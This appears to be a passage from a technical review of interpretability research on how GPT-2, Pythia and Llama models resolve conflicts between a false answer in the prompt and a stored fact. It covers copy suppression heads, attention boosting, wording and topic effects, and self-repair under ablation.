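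The paper emphasises that the intervention changes only two of the 33,264 attention weights in GPT-2 small, counted across all 144 heads for a 21-token prompt. This comparison makes the choice of weights sound more remarkable than it is, because Ortu and colleagues had already measured every head and knew which position mattered. The intervention may also produce attention patterns that never occur without it. A head's attention weights normally add up to one, but the intervention multiplies one of them after normalisation and leaves the others unchanged. If a head already gives the false word more than a fifth of its attention, multiplying that weight by five pushes it above one.

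*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated the experiment in GPT-2 small and counted how often the model's answer was the stored one.

| Multiplier | Stored answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

A multiplier of 10 did slightly better than 5, which differs slightly from the original result. At 100, the model almost never gave the stored answer and mostly produced words that were neither of the two answers. Making the false answer less likely helps only if the stored answer is the next most likely and the rest of the prediction doesn't change.

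The same study also boosted the attention weights of four random selections of heads in the same layers. With multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. Bringing out the stored answer therefore depends on which heads are boosted.

Yu and colleagues had much less success when they turned up their memory head, L15H7 in Pythia-1.4b. Ortu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Their wider range of topics may have let them pick out fewer, more specialised heads, the prompts had a different form, and they changed the attention to a single word rather than the whole head. The heads may also work differently. If L15H7 supplies geographical information, as Yu and colleagues believe, turning it up adds support for a capital but does not stop other heads from copying the false one, whereas boosting L10H7 acts directly on the copied word.

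### Copy suppression in L10H7

The Redefine prompts show that L10H7 lowers the score of a false answer, but not whether the falsehood has anything to do with it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that its main function is copy suppression, which works in three steps:

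1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends from the last token to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes it easier for "war" to win.

Another of their examples is a sentence about users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After "Adobe", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, and L10H7 lowers the score of that repetition. This kind of suppression improves the model's predictions on average because it makes the model less overconfident about repeating words.

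The findings on the Redefine prompts fit the same three steps. By layer 10, the copying heads in earlier layers have already put "Google" ahead. L10H7 then attends to "Google" and lowers its score. It cannot respond to L10H0 and L10H10, which run in parallel with it, but L11H10 can because it is a layer later. A head that favours the stored answer attends to the false word because it lowers the score of whichever word it attends to.

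McDougall and colleagues first checked this account against the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how L10H7 would change the scores of all tokens if it attended only to that one. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. In OpenWebText passages where the head attended strongly to a token, the same was true 78.24% of the time.

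They then tested which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a particular word. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was that same word. The match was weaker when they represented the word as an input instead of as a prediction. This indicates that the head compares the model's prediction with what is already in the text, rather than just matching two occurrences of a word.

To estimate how much of the head's effect this explains, they reduced L10H7 to a version that could do nothing except suppress copies. The reduced head kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those, it kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own score. Averages replaced the rest. The share of the effect explained is

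$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

$D_{\text{reduced}}$ is how far the model's predictions move when the reduced head replaces the real one, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is how far they move when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the output. Both are averages over OpenWebText, measured by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. If the reduced head did everything the real one does, $D_{\text{reduced}}$ would be zero and the result would be 100%. The 76.9% figure does not mean that L10H7 suppresses a copy 76.9% of the times it is active.

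Limiting only where the head could attend preserved 95.2% of its effect, while limiting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore concerns the head's output. The account explained a larger share of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of positions where ablating L10H7 changed the predictions most.

McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly. It could therefore suppress copied words in general and still suppress false ones more strongly than true ones, which would matter for knowledge conflicts. They analysed L11H10 in less detail. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a summary of the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that L11H10 performs copy suppression to a lesser extent.

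L10H7 also lowers the score of the correct answer in Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John, where the right completion is a name that appears earlier in the sentence. The reduction is usually too small to change the model's answer. On the Redefine prompts, the copied word is wrong, so the same behaviour happens to help the stored answer.

In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in other models. They scored heads on the name sentences and on repeated sequences of random tokens, where some heads lower the score of the token that came next the first time. Heads that suppressed the expected token on one task tended to suppress it on the other. The researchers warn that either task alone could have suggested that the heads used details specific to that task. The Redefine prompts carry the same risk. All of them contain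 a false answer, so a researcher who sees only those prompts could mistake a general response to copying for a response to falsehood.

Copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models of up to about 6.9 billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But the copy suppression heads are weaker in larger models, and the way they act on the name sentences in GPT-2 small did not carry over to Llama 2. The detailed evidence about weights comes only from L10H7, so the three Pythia heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted need to be tested separately.

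### Putting the true answer in the prompt

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* compares two explanations of why these heads favour the stored answer. The heads may suppress words the model treats as false answers, or they may suppress copying, whether the copied word is true or false. Under either explanation, boosting the heads should make "Google" less likely in the original iPhone prompt, so the original prompts can't show which is right.

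The study therefore replaced the false answer with the true one, so the example becomes "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and the boosted attention now goes to "Apple". Boosting the heads should make little difference if they suppress only false answers, but it should make the model give the true answer less often if they suppress copying in general.

True answers became steadily less common as the multiplier rose. In GPT-2 small, they fell below 90% of responses at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B, they also fell below 70% at 10, and most of the answers that replaced them were "the" or "also". On the original prompts, raising the same weights had increased the number of true answers in both models.

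Large multipliers might instead damage the prediction regardless of what the heads do. The test with random heads makes this less likely, because multipliers up to 10 did little harm there, but the study ran that test on the original prompts and only in GPT-2 small. The decline at multipliers of 5 and below is also hard to explain by extreme settings. Together with the weights of L10H7, these results make general copy suppression the better explanation, at least for GPT-2 small.

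Still, boosting the heads by a multiplier of 5 pushed the false answer below 50% on the original prompts, whereas the model seems to have kept giving the true answer much more often on the altered ones. Heads that suppress true and false words equally could produce this difference, because a true word in the prompt is supported by both copying and memory. The difference is therefore not necessarily a sign that the heads suppress true words less.

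As an invented example, suppose boosting lowers the copied word's score by 6 points. In the original prompt, "Google" starts at 16 and "Apple" at 13. "Google" falls to 10, so the answer changes to "Apple". In the altered prompt, "Apple" starts at 19 and the next-best word at 12. "Apple" falls to 13 and remains the answer, even though the heads had the same effect as in the original prompt.

The test also implies that the intervention has limited use outside the template. Ortu and colleagues knew where the false answer was and boosted the attention to that position. If the word in that position is correct, the same change makes the model less accurate. Someone using the method on an ordinary document would first have to know which statement was false, and the heads do not appear to supply that information.

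### Whether the heads also reward true copies

The original findings have held up in several reruns. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results before testing them on other wordings, domains and models. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms*, confirmed that the competition in GPT-2 takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a small set of attention heads. They also found that boosting several of the heads that favour the stored answer at once can help more than the separate effects would suggest, and that weakening the copying heads at the same time helps further. The reruns are not fully independent of one another, since Maria Heuss is a co-author of these two studies and of *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*

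But Wiegman and colleagues interpret the heads as copy regulators, which reduce the copying of false information and increase the copying of true information. The claim about false information agrees with the results above, but the claim about true information appears to contradict the experiment with true answers, in which boosting the heads made the model copy the true answer less often.

Both studies could be right if boosting the heads' attention helps the true answer only indirectly. In many of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer, as in "Apple A5 is developed by Google". Boosting the attention to "Google" lowers that word's score, and the model can then copy "Apple" from the subject. The model would copy more true information, even though the heads only lowered the score of the false answer. The altered prompts remove this possibility because the boosted attention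 goes to the true answer itself. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tests it.

The choice of measure could also contribute. Wiegman and colleagues added a measure that converts scores into shares of a fixed total, so a word's share can grow even as its score falls if other words' scores fall further. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for L10H7, because its weights usually lower the attended word's score more than almost any other word's, which should normally shrink its share too. This conclusion is less certain for L11H10, whose weights have been studied less.

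If the claim is that L10H7 itself raises the score of a true word it attends to, that conflicts with the evidence from the weights. Logit attribution on the altered prompts, with no head boosted, would test this directly. L10H7 should lower the score of "Apple" on these prompts if it performs copy suppression, and raise it if it directly rewards true copying. If it instead lowers the scores of true words less than those of false ones, the head is sensitive to truth but does not itself promote true answers.

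## What the wording and the choice of facts contribute

L10H7 and L11H10 only lower the false answer's score, so whether the true answer then wins depends on the rest of the model and on the prompt. Dotsinski et al. and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* changed the facts, the wording and the model to see how much the "Redefine" result depends on them. In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads made false answers much rarer under every wording for which they counted answers, but how often the true answer replaced the false one varied widely.

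### Subjects that contain the answer

The GPT-2 prompts that Ortu and colleagues used were filtered incorrectly, but this had little effect on their main result. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the boosting on 6,098 properly filtered prompts, the share of true answers rose from 5.0% to 44.6%, compared with a rise from 4% to about 50% in the original.

The kind of fact matters more. In 62.3% of the original GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* separated these prompts from the rest and multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by 10, the best setting in that study.

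| GPT-2 prompts | Number | True answers after boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject contains the answer | 6,229 | 71% |
| Subject does not contain it | 3,771 | 23% |

The average of the two results, weighted by the number of prompts, is

$$0.623 \times 71\% + 0.377 \times 23\% \approx 53\%.$$

This matches the overall count of 5,274 true answers out of 10,000. The headline figure of "about half" therefore describes neither group, and it would have been higher if the sample had included more product names.

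Boosting still has some effect on the prompts without a leak. With no boosting, GPT-2 gave only 412 true answers on the whole set. Even if all of them had come from the 3,771 prompts without a leak, they would make up 11% of that group, so boosting at least doubled the share of true answers. But the boosted model gave the false answer on about 32% of these prompts and neither answer on 45%, so boosting the heads often removed the false answer without producing the true one.

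The obvious explanation for the gap is that the model copies "Honda" from "Honda Aviator" once the false company's score has fallen. But the two groups also cover different kinds of facts, and a model may recall the maker of a Honda more easily than the birthplace of a minor politician. The split doesn't show which explanation is right. Boosting the heads while blocking attention to the word "Honda" in the subject would separate copying from recall.

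In Pythia-6.9B's sample, only 2,855 of the 10,000 prompts have a leak, and the gap between the two groups is much smaller. On the prompts without a leak, boosting raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* suggests that the samples differ because of how the facts were selected. A weak model can complete "Honda Aviator is produced by" correctly by repeating "Honda", so a filter that keeps only correct completions lets many such prompts through. A larger model also passes the filter on facts that it has to recall. If this is right, stricter filtering will not remove the leaks and could increase their share.

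The leaks also cast doubt on where GPT-2 stores the answer. Ortu and colleagues found that the first MLP raises the true answer's score at the subject's position, which they took as a sign that the model adds factual information there. Dotsinski and colleagues saw the same pattern for prompts about cars, whose subjects usually begin with the maker's name. For prompts about arts and entertainment, neither answer scored highly at the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, the subject positions scored lower than the other positions they plotted, and the true answer was strongest around the relation words, such as "was developed by". At least part of the GPT-2 result may therefore come from measuring the score of "Honda" at the word "Honda".

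### Correct answers without a stored fact

Even when the subject doesn't contain the answer, a model can be right without having stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish.

They looked for three kinds of shortcut. The first was an answer leaked in the subject itself. The second was a bias from names, which they detected by giving the model prompts such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and checking whether the answer to the original prompt was among its ten most likely next words. The third was a bias from the wording, which they detected by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checking whether the same answer was still in the top ten.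 They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a subject was well known enough for the model to have memorised facts about it.

They then inspected 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that Meng and colleagues had used to study where facts are stored. A shortcut was available for 510 of them, usually through the wording. Only about 478 had a well-known subject and no detectable shortcut. Most of the others concern obscure subjects, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. None of the prompts contain leaks, so not every sample from CounterFact has the leaks found in the Redefine prompts.

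These filters show that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. To find out whether the difference matters inside the model, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for each case:

- Exact recall: the subject is well known, the answer is correct and stable across rewordings, and no filter detects a shortcut.
- Heuristics: the subject is invented, so the model can't have memorised anything about it, but it still answers consistently. GPT-2 XL makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan.
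- Guesswork: the subject is obscure, and the answer changes when the wording does.

A fourth set contains ordinary Wikipedia sentences that do not require a fact. The researchers then repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment, which scrambled the subject and restored one part of the computation at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token clearly stood out only for exact recall. For guesswork, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered more, and for heuristics no position was decisive.

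A mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts produced the familiar recall pattern, even though 67% of the prompts did not involve exact recall. Results averaged over prompts can therefore look like evidence about stored facts even when most of the prompts don't rely on any. Saynova and colleagues do not claim that this happened in the earlier studies.

The attention results are more relevant to knowledge conflicts. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics. Attention heads that retrieve a stored fact from the subject would therefore contribute little on heuristic prompts.

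Neither follow-up study sorted the prompts by all three shortcuts, so the effect on the Redefine experiments can only be inferred. Suppose a prompt states that Giuseppe Angeli is a citizen of France, and the model would otherwise say Italy because of his name. Copying then competes with a guess, so the prompt contains no knowledge conflict in the strict sense. L10H7 would lower the score of "France" as usual, because it responds to the copied word. A head that recalls facts might contribute nothing, and including such prompts in an average would understate its role.

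### A question instead of a repeated sentence

To make copying harder, Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They used a language model to write the questions, and kept a question only if the tested model answered it correctly without the false statement and gave either the true answer or the false one when the statement was present.

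On the remaining 4,329 prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer 49.8% of the time with no intervention, compared with 5.0% when the prompt included the repeated sentence. Changing the wording therefore raised the rate of true answers about as much as boosting the two heads did.

The two percentages come from different sets of prompts, and the extra filter favours facts that the model can produce in more than one wording. These differences can explain only a small part of the rise. Most of the questions come from the same 6,098 facts, on which the repeated sentence produced 304 true answers. If all 304 had passed the filter, they would make up 7% of the 4,329 questions. The researchers added some new prompts, but these would have to give very different results to account for the rest.

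Combining the question with boosting by a factor of 5 produced what looks like a near-complete victory for the true answer, 94%. But that percentage leaves out every prompt on which the model gave neither answer. GPT-2 gave 2,751 true answers, 175 false ones and 1,403 others:

$$\frac{2751}{2751 + 175} = 94.0\%, \qquad \frac{2751}{4329} = 63.5\%.$$

The second figure is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Boosting removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. With the repeated sentence, boosting removed 2,617 false answers and added 2,418 true ones, so true answers replaced nearly all the false ones it removed.

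The multiplier may be too large for the questions. Ortu and colleagues chose 5 because it worked best against a repeated sentence, which encourages copying. When copying is weaker, a smaller multiplier might bring out the true answer with less damage to the rest of the prediction, but Dotsinski and colleagues did not report other multipliers for the questions. The format may also matter, because "Answer:" can naturally be followed by words such as "The", whereas "iPhone was developed by" is usually followed by a name.

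The change of format also affected the larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, the true answer now had a higher average score than the false one, which reverses the original finding. The false answer's final score fell by about 20% in GPT-2 and by less than 10% in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely less on blind repetition. This is weak evidence, because only differences between scores affect the prediction. Adding the same amount to every score would change the percentages without changing any answer.

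### Opening words and sentence structures

Dotsinski and colleagues also kept the repeated sentence and replaced "Redefine" with other words. The table gives the share of true answers among all prompts in GPT-2. The last column shows how many times larger the ratio of true to false answers became after boosting by a factor of 5. For "Redefine", the ratio became about 16 times larger, rising from 0.05 to 0.86.

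| Start of prompt | True answers, no boosting | True answers, boosted | Growth in ratio of true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | 6.2% | 47.4% | 15 times |
| Assess | 6.4% | 46.6% | 14 times |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 44.6% | 16 times |
| Verify | 4.2% | 40.8% | 17 times |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 30.9% | 13 times |
| Review | 1.9% | 29.9% | 23 times |
| Redefine, then a question | 49.8% | 63.5% | 16 times |

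"Fact Check" made GPT-2 repeat the false statement more often than "Redefine" did. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Fact Check" and "Review" often appear in titles of articles that found evidence for a claim, while "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about what follows.

They conclude that the effectiveness of boosting depends largely on the opening word, because the gap between the best and worst words grew from about 4 percentage points to 17. Measured by the ratio of true to false answers, however, boosting had a broadly similar effect for every opening. The effect was largest for "Review", which ended with the lowest share of true answers only because it started so far behind. The opening word seems to change how strongly the model tends to copy, while the boosted heads counteract copying by a similar amount each time. The ratio is only a rough guide because it ignores answers that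 are neither true nor false, which are common for the questions.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tested nine more openings, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true", and measured the heads by logit attribution. The important heads in GPT-2 favoured the same answer under every opening, with only limited variation in strength. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not bring out the true answer. The evidence that these heads oppose the false answer is therefore stronger than the variation in the percentages suggests.

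The same study varied the grammar of the two sentences. "Plain" is the original form, "iPhone was developed by Google". "Consider" changes it to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and "People know" changes it to "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google". The table shows the number of true answers out of 10,000 before and after boosting by a factor of 5.

| False statement | Plain ending | "Consider" ending | "People know" ending |
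|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 412 → 5,032 | 603 → 6,175 | 749 → 6,066 |
| Consider | 2,186 → 7,651 | 45 → 2,896 | 259 → 5,636 |
| People know | 1,928 → 6,988 | 761 → 6,126 | 10 → 2,990 |

Boosting raised the number of true answers in all nine combinations. When the two sentences had the same form, GPT-2 copied more. This effect was strongest for the longer forms, where only 45 and 10 true answers remained, perhaps because a longer repeated passage gives the copying heads more to match.

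A multiplier of 10 also worked better than 5 when the forms matched, but 5 worked better when they differed. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* attributes this to weaker copying in the mixed prompts, which therefore need less correction. This difference also makes it plausible that too large a multiplier caused the many other answers to the questions. But all nine combinations repeat "was developed by" just before the answer, so they depart less from the template than a question does.

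Evidence from other tasks is mixed on how much wording changes a circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether a model picks a singular or plural verb. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express the task in countless ways.

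*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much less variation in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, when they rated sentences. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing new examples did. In one case, the original and reworded circuits shared 74.9% of their connections, while circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%. The circuits shared more than 45% of their components in every comparison, even when their connections differed more. A model can therefore use the same heads for two wordings even if the heads connect differently.

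The search method can also make two wordings seem to need different circuits when one circuit works for both. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt on which a standard method found no adequate circuit in GPT-2 small, although circuits found on rewordings of the prompt reproduced the model's behaviour on the original.

### Topics and heads that change sides

Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 topics with an automatic classifier and found that over half are about cars or computers. After boosting, GPT-2 gave the true answer more often than the false one in only three topics: "Autos and Vehicles", "Computers and Electronics", and "Internet and Telecom". In the others, it still mostly gave the false answer.

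They conclude that prompts on different topics activate different heads. The leaks could explain much of this pattern more simply. Almost all prompts about cars and computers ask which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name. Prompts about entertainment ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, and the subject's name rarely contains the answer. Even if the same two heads lowered the false answer's score equally on every topic, the true answer would still win mainly where the model could copy it from the subject. Comparing topics among prompts without leaks would show how much of the difference remains.

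Dotsinski and colleagues also tested facts from outside CounterFact, using MQuAKE, a dataset built to test edits to a model's knowledge. Its facts are mostly about entertainment, sport, law and government. GPT-2 small knew few of them well enough for a test. It could complete only about 500 of 8,346, and 228 remained after the researchers dropped prompts on which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. For most topics, boosting the heads had little effect. It raised the number of true answers from 2 to 8 on the nine "Computers and Electronics" prompts, but made false answers about "People and Society" more common. With so few prompts in one of these groups, the results are only weak evidence that the intervention works less well outside CounterFact.

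*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* provides better evidence about the heads because it measured their contributions for different types of subject and answer. The most influential heads in GPT-2 varied in strength but always favoured the same side. The type of answer made far more difference than the type of subject, in a comparison with 124 prompts per group.

In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, the effect of some heads depends on the type of answer. L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted, favours the true answer when the answer is a place or a language but has little effect when it is an organisation. L21H7 shows roughly the opposite pattern, although its overall contribution is much smaller. Two other heads, L24H5 and L18H10, favour the true answer for some types and the false answer for others. L24H5, for example, favours the false answer on questions about places and the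 true answer on questions about languages.

A search based on averages would miss both of these heads. Over the whole dataset, L24H5's mean contribution to the gap between the two answers is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, because its effects on individual prompts are often large but cancel out in the average. A list of important heads can therefore depend on the mixture of questions, even if the template stays the same.

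The heads that change sides may be promoting particular words rather than switching between memory and context in general. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* examined L24H5's weights and found that almost all the words they promoted related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. A head that always promotes such words would favour an answer of that kind whether it was true or false. If "English" is the true answer more often than the false one in the language questions, the head would look like a memory head on those questions. The study does not test this explanation, but it could be tested by comparing cases where a word is the true answer with cases where the same word is the false one.

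The study suggests that heads specialise more in larger models. It compared only one small model with one larger model from a different family, so the difference could also come from their design or training data. Even so, findings from GPT-2 can't be assumed to hold in other models, because its known heads keep their roles when the type of answer changes, while some of the influential heads in Pythia-6.9B do not.

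### Llama 3.1 8B

The method that had worked on GPT-2 and Pythia was much less successful on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues used logit attribution to find one head that strongly promoted the false answer, L27H20, and two that did most to promote the true one, L28H15 and L31H14. Switching off the first or boosting the other two by a factor of 5 raised the share of true answers on the model's filtered Redefine prompts from 15% to no more than 22%. If every other answer was false, the ratio of true to false answers grew by a factor of about 1.6, compared with at least 13 in GPT-2.

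Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread the computation over many heads, or that the measurement may miss the heads that matter. Their results give some reason to suspect the measurement. The first 15 layers had practically no effect on either answer's score, and layers before about 23 contributed little to the gap between the two scores. Both scores then jumped in the last layer, which accounted for about half of their final values.

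Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied a version of the same model with activation patching. They trained it to obey instructions to use only the prompt or to ignore it, then proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on two prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions.
2. At the last token, they copied the output of the attention blocks in layers 12 to 16 from one run into the other.
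3. They checked which answer the model gave, and found that the copied outputs were enough to switch it in either direction.

When they switched the model towards the prompt's answer, that answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to carry information about which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer. Logit attribution measures only direct effects, so it would attribute little to the earlier layers, which lie mostly in the part of the model where Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost nothing.

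Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that controls which source the model uses. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's position along this direction to a fixed value for each source. The trained model then gave the right answer for both sources on 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of the questions in the chat version of Llama without the special training. In the base model, which Dotsinski and colleagues used, it worked well when the prompt included ten worked examples and failed completely without them.

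This is good evidence that logit attribution can overlook decisive layers in Llama. It is weaker evidence about the Redefine prompts, which have no explicit instruction to ignore a source and no worked examples. The patching also replaced the output of all 160 heads in the five layers, so it doesn't show whether a few of them produce most of the effect.

Results from the closely related Llama 3 8B suggest that the method used to find heads and the number of heads changed both matter. PH3, which uses path patching and removes many heads at once, greatly improved that model's answers about company headquarters. Attention heads can therefore strongly influence how this family of models resolves a conflict, but PH3 may have needed to remove dozens of them to succeed. Copy suppression heads also tend to be weaker in larger models, so boosting two of them might have little effect even if the measurement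 had identified them correctly.

The rise from 15% to 22% therefore shows that the GPT-2 recipe does not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, but not why. Path patching on the same Redefine prompts could help decide between the explanations. If removing a few of its top-ranked heads changed most answers, logit attribution would have picked the wrong heads. If the effect grew only gradually as more heads were removed, the computation would probably be spread across many heads.

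## How self-repair distorts the measured importance of a head

Logit attribution identified L27H20 as strongly promoting the false answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but ablating it raised the share of true answers by at most seven percentage points. Later parts of the model may have compensated for the missing head, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair can make a head look important under attribution but unimportant under ablation.

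### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to an answer's score while everything else stays fixed. Logit attribution estimates this quantity. The total effect is how much the score changes when a researcher removes the head and lets the rest of the model respond, which is what ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

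$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's score after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of "London", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Self-repair makes up the other 2.5 points, so the head looks much more important under attribution than under ablation.

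*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to illustrate two ways the same two measurements can arise. A backup component may start supplying the answer when the head is removed. Or a later component may cancel most of the head's output in every normal run (erasure), and stop when there is nothing left to cancel.

| | Head, normal run | Later component, normal run | Total, normal run | Later component, head removed | Total, head removed |
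|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Erasure | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When there is a backup, the head normally supplies all three points, so ablation understates its importance. Attribution overstates it when there is erasure, because only half a point of the head's output survives even without ablation.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small by accident. In their Mary-and-John sentences, three heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check that they had missed no others, they ablated all three at once, and the logit gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then revealed eight other heads that had taken over. Four of these behaved much like the original three even before the ablation, while the rest behaved in more varied ways, such as copying both names equally.

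Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured how much the backup heads took over. Removing the three heads reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57 points, so the backups cause part of the recovery.

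The three original heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, also copy the false answer on the "Redefine" prompts. Removing them there might likewise change little, though it is uncertain whether the same backups respond to a different kind of prompt.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair on factual prompts, which are closer to knowledge conflicts. They used 1,209 prompts that a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family completes correctly. The prompts had no false statement in front of them. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results. They then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the replacement.

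In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also compensated by lowering the answer's score less than usual. Together, these two responses recovered about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a model. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for backups, though it might still contribute to them in GPT-2. The experiment is limited evidence about conflict heads because it removed whole layers and no false answer competed with the stored one.

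### What restores the score

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text rather than narrow tasks. They removed single heads from several families of models and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore nothing on one token and more than the original effect on another. Without removing anything, Yu and colleagues saw similar variation in which heads were prominent across 20 randomly chosen capital-city prompts.

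Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before the final comparison with the vocabulary, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no other heads or MLPs after it, the change in the answer's score is

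$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the answer's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.3 points and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component compensates for the missing head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough because they had to limit extreme values to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

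The figure probably overstates the problem for knowledge conflicts, where researchers usually measure the gap between two answers. If the rival answer in the example scores 14, rescaling raises its score too, and the one-point gap grows by only 0.02. Two recent studies that measure gaps found that normalisation plays a small role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses checked in chat models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that it contributed no more than 0.21 points in GPT-2 XL.

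Individual MLP neurons can matter more. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that normally lower the right answer's score but lower it less when a head is removed. After they removed one head from Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons helped most varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A list of repairing neurons from capital-city questions might therefore be little use for other facts.

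Gupta and colleagues measured all the sources together on sentences like those about Mary and John. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the gap:

- 0.32 points came from copy suppression heads, which had less to suppress.
- 0.51 points came from all the other heads and MLPs.
- The remaining 0.14 points or so came from normalisation.

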